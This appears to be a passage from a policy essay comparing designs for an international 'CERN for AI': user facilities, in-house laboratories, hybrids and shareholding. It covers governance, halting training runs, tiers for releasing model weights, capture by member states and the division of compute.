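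The provisions for halting a training run are weaker. The member states would get reports only once a quarter, which is far too slow for an agent that has just reached the internet, so the management has to be able to act alone. The Director of Security is the obvious person to order a halt, but the Executive Director can dismiss any other director, so a Director of Security who stops the most important run of the year could lose the job for it. Requiring the member states' consent to dismiss the Director of Security would help.

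For releasing its most advanced models, CFG proposes three steps, which become stricter as the models become more dangerous:

1. The institution publishes the weights, so that small companies can build on them.
2. If publication is too risky, it licenses the weights to qualified companies, which help to fund its programmes in return.
3. If even that is too risky, it keeps the weights and sells hosted access through its own product team.

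The stricter steps also bring in more money, so the institution would not lose income by admitting that a model is dangerous. But it might exaggerate a risk to sell what it could safely give away. The experts who judge the risk should therefore have no responsibility for the budget.

The steps apply to each new model and cannot undo an earlier release. Sastry and colleagues add that an institution could also move in the opposite direction, starting with hosted access or licences and publishing the weights later, perhaps once more capable models have surpassed them. When testers are unsure, starting with strict terms is safer because the institution can relax them later.

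### Where member states can block or capture a decision

Under CFG's design, voting power depends partly on how much each country invests, and major decisions need a weighted supermajority. The threshold for that majority affects which countries can block a decision. If votes were exactly proportional to investment and shares matched those at CERN, where Germany pays slightly more than a fifth, Germany could block a decision alone under a four-fifths threshold. Under a three-quarters threshold, it would need partners that together paid another 5 per cent. If the seven founders of the European Future AI Initiative had equal votes and decisions needed a two-thirds majority, any three founders could block a decision.

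A supermajority requirement lets a minority of members block a decision, and how dangerous that is depends on the decision. A minority could prevent a model's release, but it could also keep a training run going when most members want to stop it. A cautious institution would therefore set a high voting threshold for releasing a model and a low one for stopping a training run.

Sastry and colleagues go further and imagine that the project could halt temporarily whenever any member has serious concerns about the next phase. That would protect small countries, but it could also delay the work considerably. If each of 20 members stopped the work for a month once every five years, the laboratory would be idle for four months of every year. Some of those halts would have little to do with safety, because a member could threaten one to win a research site or a cheaper licence. A possible compromise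 is to let any member stop a run for a week and require a majority to extend the halt.

Every government will want a licence for one of its own companies, and it can delay a release until it gets one. Petropoulos and colleagues see the same danger in funding, where states might favour projects that benefit their own industries, so they would keep member states out of day-to-day decisions.

A coalition of member states could also gain control less visibly, through appointments. The member states would choose the Executive Director and the first members of both expert boards, so a large enough coalition could fill all three with its allies. Members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors and leave at different times, which would slow a takeover, but the member states would still have to approve each successor. Member states would also approve each other's representatives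 by supermajority, and could use that vote to keep out a critic.

A captured laboratory would be much more dangerous than a captured user facility. Governments could use control of a facility's allocations to favour their own universities, which would be unfair and wasteful, but with control of the only frontier laboratory they could deny everyone else the technology. Sastry and colleagues describe monopoly by an oppressive or illegitimate government as the worst case of centralisation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* adds that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state. A small member that objected could stop paying and leave, but it could not switch off the model it had helped to fund.

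## Choosing or combining the two models for a given purpose

Governments that call for a "CERN for AI" may want better tools for their scientists, safer models from American companies, a frontier model of their own or an end to the race between developers. Four questions help to decide which kind of institution would serve each purpose:

- Will somebody else lend the model the work needs, and keep lending it?
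- Can the researchers publish what they find?
- Can separate teams do the work, or does it need one team under one management?
- Will the existing developers carry on as before?

| Purpose | Will anyone lend the model? | Can researchers share the results? | Model it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI for science | Released models yes, unreleased ones rarely | Nearly all of them | User facility |
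| Safety research on existing frontier models | Only the developers can, and they have reasons to refuse | Most of them, after a check | User facility with a small research staff |
| An independent frontier capability | Yes, but the lender can stop | Members will want to keep some back | In-house laboratory |
| One merged project | The developers would have to contribute their own | Safety findings yes, training methods mostly no | In-house laboratory with a user programme |

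### Public AI for science

Koukoulopoulos proposes a public frontier AI for scientists, with free basic access and larger grants on application. A user facility suits this purpose because mathematicians, chemists and historians have their own questions, and no head of research could sensibly set the agenda for all of them. They also intend to publish, and one team's project rarely depends on another's.

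It is less clear whether the facility would also have to build a model. Koukoulopoulos has four objections to leaving frontier AI to a few companies. Two concern the confidentiality of sensitive data and unpublished ideas, which a facility can protect by running borrowed models on its own machines. The third is that companies compete to announce spectacular results quickly, whereas a theorem is most useful to mathematicians once they have checked and understood it. A facility can't slow the companies down, but its reviewers could favour projects that verify and explain results, including those an AI found first.

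Unequal access is harder to fix. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than the best one it offers the public. Outside mathematicians could not have used that model even with a paid subscription. Koukoulopoulos fears a two-tier system in which the few researchers whom companies employ or select can do work that nobody else can.

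To close that gap, a public institution would need a model as good as the companies' unreleased ones, which would require an in-house laboratory at the frontier. That is a very expensive way to help scientists. Most of them would benefit greatly from reliable access to a released model, so a user facility seems the better first step.

In October 2026 the European Commission invited companies and foundations to pledge support in kind to RAISE. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Mistral and Nvidia among the first seven to commit. A pledge can be access to advanced models or compute, but it can also be training or software licences, so a long list of donors does not guarantee access to a frontier model. Donors can also withdraw, as NAIRR's paused cloud providers show. A facility would be safer with a contract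 that lets it keep running a given model version for, say, three years.

The institution could also buy access to AI models in bulk. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" modelled partly on Gavi, an alliance that negotiates vaccine contracts for low-income countries. The Collaborative would pool its members' money to acquire models, or to develop ones for languages and needs that companies neglect. Ho and colleagues question whether this is an effective way to help poorer societies, which often lack the infrastructure and training to use AI. That objection applies much less to well-equipped universities.

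Some mathematicians prefer to work with the companies. Thirty-two of them, from universities, government and industry, met at Harvard in October 2026. They recommended lasting partnerships among these sectors, guided by the mathematics community, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). Such partnerships might give some outsiders access to unreleased models. But if the companies chose who got access, the two-tier system that worries Koukoulopoulos would remain.

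### Safety research on other developers' models

Ho and colleagues also propose an "AI Safety Project", modelled on CERN and ITER. It would have a lot of compute, its own engineers and models on loan from the leading developers. It would recruit leading experts, including some who don't yet work on AI safety, to make advanced models more reliable and harder to misuse. The argument for shared funding is that safety research may otherwise get too little money, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay for it.

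Training a new model in-house would not achieve this, because people need to know whether the models they already use are safe. Studying a public model with different data and training would reveal only so much about those. The project therefore has to borrow resources, but not always all of them. Ho and colleagues think that ordinary queries are enough for designing safety tests and for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Researchers who study a model's inner workings need its weights and architecture, though perhaps not those of the newest model. Experiments on how training shapes behaviour, like those on Isambard-AI, can start with only chips. A user facility can lend all of these.

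The developers have good reasons to refuse, because someone with access to a model might copy the weights, train an imitation on its answers or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, dividing up information and limiting each person's access to the model. But they also expect researchers at the project to benefit from sharing information closely, and every internal barrier reduces that benefit. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they presumably knew developers' concerns.

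Their other concern is that the project would take safety researchers away from the developers. A researcher who leaves OpenAI no longer sees how OpenAI trains its models and can't object in a meeting when a run looks dangerous. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, which would let researchers keep their jobs while working at the project. If the developer kept paying their salaries, these researchers would in effect be users. That would suit someone inventing a new test, but not someone judging whether their employer's model passes it. The project would need university evaluators and a few permanent staff to make those judgments.

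If the developers won't lend their models at all, hiring more staff will not help. Governments would have to make access a legal condition of selling models in their countries. Otherwise the project would have to use open-weight models and accept that some findings won't carry over to closed ones.

### An independent frontier capability

A group of states that wants its own frontier models, as the Oxford blueprint proposes, has to build them in-house. Companies sell these states access today, but the states want models they can still use if the companies stop. The data, architecture and training teams also have to work together every day, which separate outside projects can't do.

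Enlarging an existing user facility would be a poor substitute for an in-house frontier laboratory. In early 2025 Petropoulos and colleagues noted that the EU's investment limit for one AI Factory, €400 million, would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. Companies were then building clusters of more than 100,000. They also objected that the AI Factories have no targeted research strategy, which is a weakness in a frontier laboratory but normal for a facility whose users choose the questions.

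The states should ask how much independence they need before they pay for a laboratory. A facility that keeps copies of the best open-weight models has tools that no foreign supplier can switch off, and the copies cost almost nothing. These copies could protect hospitals and tax offices against a sudden loss of service, but they would not give a country the newest cyber defences.

### One project in place of several

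In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and one of Ho's co-authors, proposes merging the leading developers' efforts into one civilian project. One reason for the merger is that the best security engineer and the best safety engineer each work for only one developer, which may not be the one with the most capable model. Another is that a project far ahead of everyone else could take its time over safety, because a small rival couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety.

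The plan has four steps, which would overlap in practice:

1. Companies and governments develop chips and data centres that meet RAND's highest security level.
2. They pool their safety research, test each other's models and agree on conditions for training more powerful ones.
3. They combine compute, engineers and methods to train models well beyond human ability, with tests at agreed milestones.
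4. They spread the benefits through remote access and through weaker models that others can run themselves.

Only the third step needs an in-house laboratory. The first two are joint research that companies could begin while they still compete. In the second step, Brundage would also let outside scientists study the inner workings of the most capable models, on site or through specially designed software, which would create a user programme inside a closed project. When Brundage wrote, outsiders could do such work only on open models, which were somewhat less capable than the leading ones.

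If the existing developers don't join, the project is just one more competitor. Brundage suggests that they commit compute in turns. One company might contribute 1 per cent of its chips, a second might match it, the first might go up to 3 per cent, and so on. That way, no company takes a large risk at any one step. The developers could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed.

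Taking turns may not remove the risk. If each company tripled the share of compute it had committed at every turn, that share would go from 1 per cent to 3, 9, 27 and then 81. After three turns the company would have committed less than a tenth, but the last turn alone would add more than half. Steps of 5 percentage points would be safer, but they would take 16 turns to reach 80 per cent. At one turn a quarter, that is nearly four years, and several generations of models would appear in the meantime.

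Brundage accepts that a badly designed project could concentrate power dangerously, and proposes keeping the machines together but spreading out the decisions, perhaps leaving some to people chosen at random. Brundage is unsure whether the plan is right and hasn't settled how to handle military uses. Governments could still fund the first two steps now, better security and shared safety research, because both would be useful even if the merger never happened.

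### Two tracks in one institution

Petropoulos and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, combine outside and in-house work in one institution. They take the outside track from ARPA, the American defence research agency (now DARPA) that created the forerunner of the internet. The in-house track follows focused research organisations, which hire a full-time team to work on one technical problem. A programme goes through five stages:

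1. The institution publishes an open call or names a field in which it wants ideas.
2. A director on probation refines a plan and defends it before experts.
3. If the management approves the plan, it places the programme in the upper or lower security tier. Work that others could turn to harmful use, such as AI for cybersecurity, belongs in the upper tier.
4. The management chooses a track. On the outside track, the director awards grants, sets challenges and recruits universities and companies as partners. On the in-house track, the director leads a single team, often with a security liaison.
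5. After five to seven years the programme ends, and the institution publishes the results or licenses them to companies.

Upper-tier work almost always goes in-house. Some lower-tier programmes that need close collaboration, such as scaling up a large model or combining ideas from many groups, also go in-house. It makes sense to judge the need for secrecy separately from the need for close collaboration, because the people who clean public text for a training run may handle nothing secret but still need to talk to the training team every day.

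This arrangement also makes it easier to share the benefits among member states. The sensitive work needs one carefully chosen site, but outside programmes can go to many countries, so a member that doesn't get the laboratory can still get a programme.

Petropoulos and colleagues would hire "systems engineers" to keep the programmes in touch with each other. They would follow the work of the whole institution, look for practical uses and notice when two teams are waiting for each other. For example, one team may be waiting for an algorithm before it designs a chip, while another is waiting for the chip before it writes the algorithm. DARPA spent 7 to 9 per cent of its research budget on such people in 2017. The same share of the 3,000 staff in CFG's budget would be 210 to 270 people. Petropoulos and colleagues would also commit at least a quarter of compute and staff spending to foundational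 research, which might otherwise lose out to work with faster results.

The outside track resembles a user programme, except that partners work on the director's problem instead of bringing their own. A chemist whose idea fits no director's plan would get nothing. An institution that also wants to serve science in general would have to add ordinary allocations with merit review.

A hybrid can reserve some time for its own staff and its director, as the American user facilities can under Dehmer's rules. It should publish how much it reserves for each, so that users know how many hours they are competing for.

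### Building a model with a company

An institution can also get a new model without setting up its own training laboratory. On 15 October 2026, CERN and Mistral signed a statement of intent to develop a "Large Physics Model". CERN has the physicists, the data and experience with large-scale computing, while Mistral knows how to train large models.

The plan is to train a single model on billions of simulated proton collisions. Specialised programs currently reconstruct particles from the detectors' signals in stages. The model could learn all of these stages, and could also flag unexpected signals or help evaluate designs for future detectors. CERN will need better tools soon, because the upgraded LHC should start around 2030 and produce ten times as many collisions.

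Because of the partnership, CERN doesn't have to recruit its own team of people who have led large training runs. Sharing the model is also an easy decision, because a model of particle collisions won't help anyone write malware. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the aim was AI that could serve the whole physics community and that physicists could share.

However, CERN has announced only a statement of intent, with no terms for who will own the weights or pay for the compute. An institution that wants a general-purpose model on this pattern should settle both before training starts, along with the right to have another company train the next version. Otherwise it could end up with an ageing model that only its partner knows how to replace.

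### Dividing 100,000 chips

A hybrid with one large machine has to decide how many chips each part gets. Suppose it has 100,000 of the chips assumed in the earlier examples, busy 85 per cent of the time:

100,000 × 8,760 × 0.85 ≈ 745 million chip-hours a year

The table compares a split that favours the laboratory with one that favours users.

| | Laboratory first | Users first |
|---|---|---|
| In-house teams | 70,000 chips | 30,000 chips |
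| Outside users | 20,000 chips | 60,000 chips |
| Reserve | 10,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
| Largest 90-day training run | 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations | 7.9 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Each of 500 outside projects | 298,000 chip-hours a year | 894,000 chip-hours a year |

The laboratory-first run would use about five times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, and the users-first run would use about twice that model's compute. The reserve covers the director's urgent grants, small staff projects and outside evaluators. It also has to replace the time that users lose in a safety halt. Replacing the time lost in an 11-day halt would take about 600 chips for a year under the laboratory-first split and 1,800 under the users-first split.

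Suppose the run takes 120 days instead of 90 because engineers had to go back to an earlier copy of the weights. For the extra 30 days, the run occupies all the in-house chips, and the in-house teams have nowhere to run their planned experiments.

| During the 30-day overrun | Laboratory first | Users first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments without chips | 42.8 million chip-hours | 18.4 million chip-hours |
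| Available from the whole reserve | 6.1 million | 6.1 million |
| Taken from users, if the rules allow it | 12.2 million, from all of their chips | 12.2 million, from a third of their chips |
| Still missing | 24.5 million | None |

Under either split, the average outside project would lose about 24,000 chip-hours, which is 8 per cent of its yearly total with the laboratory first and just under 3 per cent with users first. With the laboratory first, every outside project would stop for a month, and the in-house teams would still lose more than half of their experiments. With users first, a generous share is not enough to protect users, because taking a third of their chips would solve the whole problem and the head of research would therefore have a stronger reason to ask for them.

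The laboratory should have to absorb its own overruns. It could borrow up to half of the reserve, but none of the users' chips. It would then lose most of a month's experiments, which would delay the next model. That seems fair, because the users didn't help plan the run.

An institution may also control only part of a site. The Centre for Future Generations wants RAISE to adopt the two-track design and become the main user of the public share of the AI Gigafactories. The Centre expects the EU to control compute only in proportion to what it invests. If €10 billion of the €30 billion is public money, every chip count in the first table would fall to a third, and the laboratory-first training run would be only about 1.6 times as large as Llama 3.1's.

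### How a hybrid fails

Staff can crowd out users without anyone intending it. Staff know the machine and see the director every week, and their one large job looks more urgent than any of the users' 500 small ones. CERN largely avoids this because its staff mostly build and run the accelerators, and few of them compete with users for the beam. In an AI institution that combines the two models, both groups want the same chips. Every month, the institution should publish the hours it promised to users and the hours they received, and it should let the users' organisation complain directly to the member states.

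The strictest security rules can also spread to everyone, because a security director is blamed for leaks but not for experiments that the rules prevent, and because one set of rules is simpler to manage. In the earlier example of 500 projects with five members each, thoroughly vetting everyone took 25,000 hours. If only a tenth of the members need it, vetting takes 2,500 hours and the other 2,250 people can start without the delay. Giving the upper tier its own buildings, networks and accounts makes it easier to keep its rules separate.

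Even then, a programme can change tier. Outside partners may start on something harmless and discover a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards. If the institution moves the work to the upper tier, they could lose access to their own project. The grant agreement should set out in advance who may continue, what the partners can keep and who can review the decision. Petropoulos and colleagues also expect that AI may one day be dangerous enough to require security clearances across much of the institution. They would define beforehand what would trigger such changes, which would at least give outside partners some warning.

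A hybrid can also be too small for both of its jobs. If it split a 24,000-chip machine evenly, the in-house teams could do a 90-day run of about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Each of the 500 outside projects would get about 179,000 chip-hours, half of what it could get from the whole machine. Founders should work out the smallest useful size of each part and drop one if they can't afford both. With a small budget, they should usually drop the laboratory, because a user facility can still do useful work at half the size.

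### Buying shares instead

States could also leave development to companies and buy shares in them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities. He would let people, funds and governments around the world invest in one or more AGI companies, which would operate under the host government's safety rules. Foreign shareholders would then have less reason to race against these companies or sabotage them, and influential investors everywhere would have a reason to keep the companies from being seized.

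Bostrom compares a privately funded company with a "CERN for AGI". The company could rely on existing company law and raise money from private investors. An international project would need a new organisation and enormous public funding, and today's developers might resist it. It would also have trouble keeping secrets, because its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. Bostrom concedes that it could be fairer than a purely American government project and more acceptable to rival powers.

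Owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control, however. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Suppose a company issues 1 billion one-vote shares, 100 million 10-vote shares and 10 million 1,000-vote shares, and every share earns the same profit. A government that buys a fifth of the one-vote shares would get 18 per cent of the profits but only 1.7 per cent of the votes. The owners of the 1,000-vote shares, perhaps the founders, would have 83 per cent of the votes and less than 1 per cent of the profits.

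Foreign investors also have to trust the host government not to take over the company. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries and even a shared off switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a digital key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them kept sending signed messages. Any six countries could stop the machines by not sending theirs. The United States seems unlikely to agree to that.

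Bostrom also argues that shareholding would spread the gains more evenly than a nationalised American project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares, and at 0.96 for a project that belongs only to Americans, in equal parts. But the advantage nearly disappears when shareholding is compared with a project that belongs equally to the people of CERN's 25 member states. They make up roughly 6.5 per cent of the world's population, so the same method gives a coefficient of about 0.93.

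Shares in AI companies might let more countries profit from AI, and Bostrom thinks they could slightly reduce the pressure to race. They would not give a chemist a model to use or a safety researcher access to weights. They would not guarantee supply either. Bostrom accepts that the United States might restrict sales of its best AI, and a country could still receive dividends from a company that was no longer allowed to serve its hospitals. But a government's sovereign wealth fund can hold shares while its research ministry pays for a user facility.
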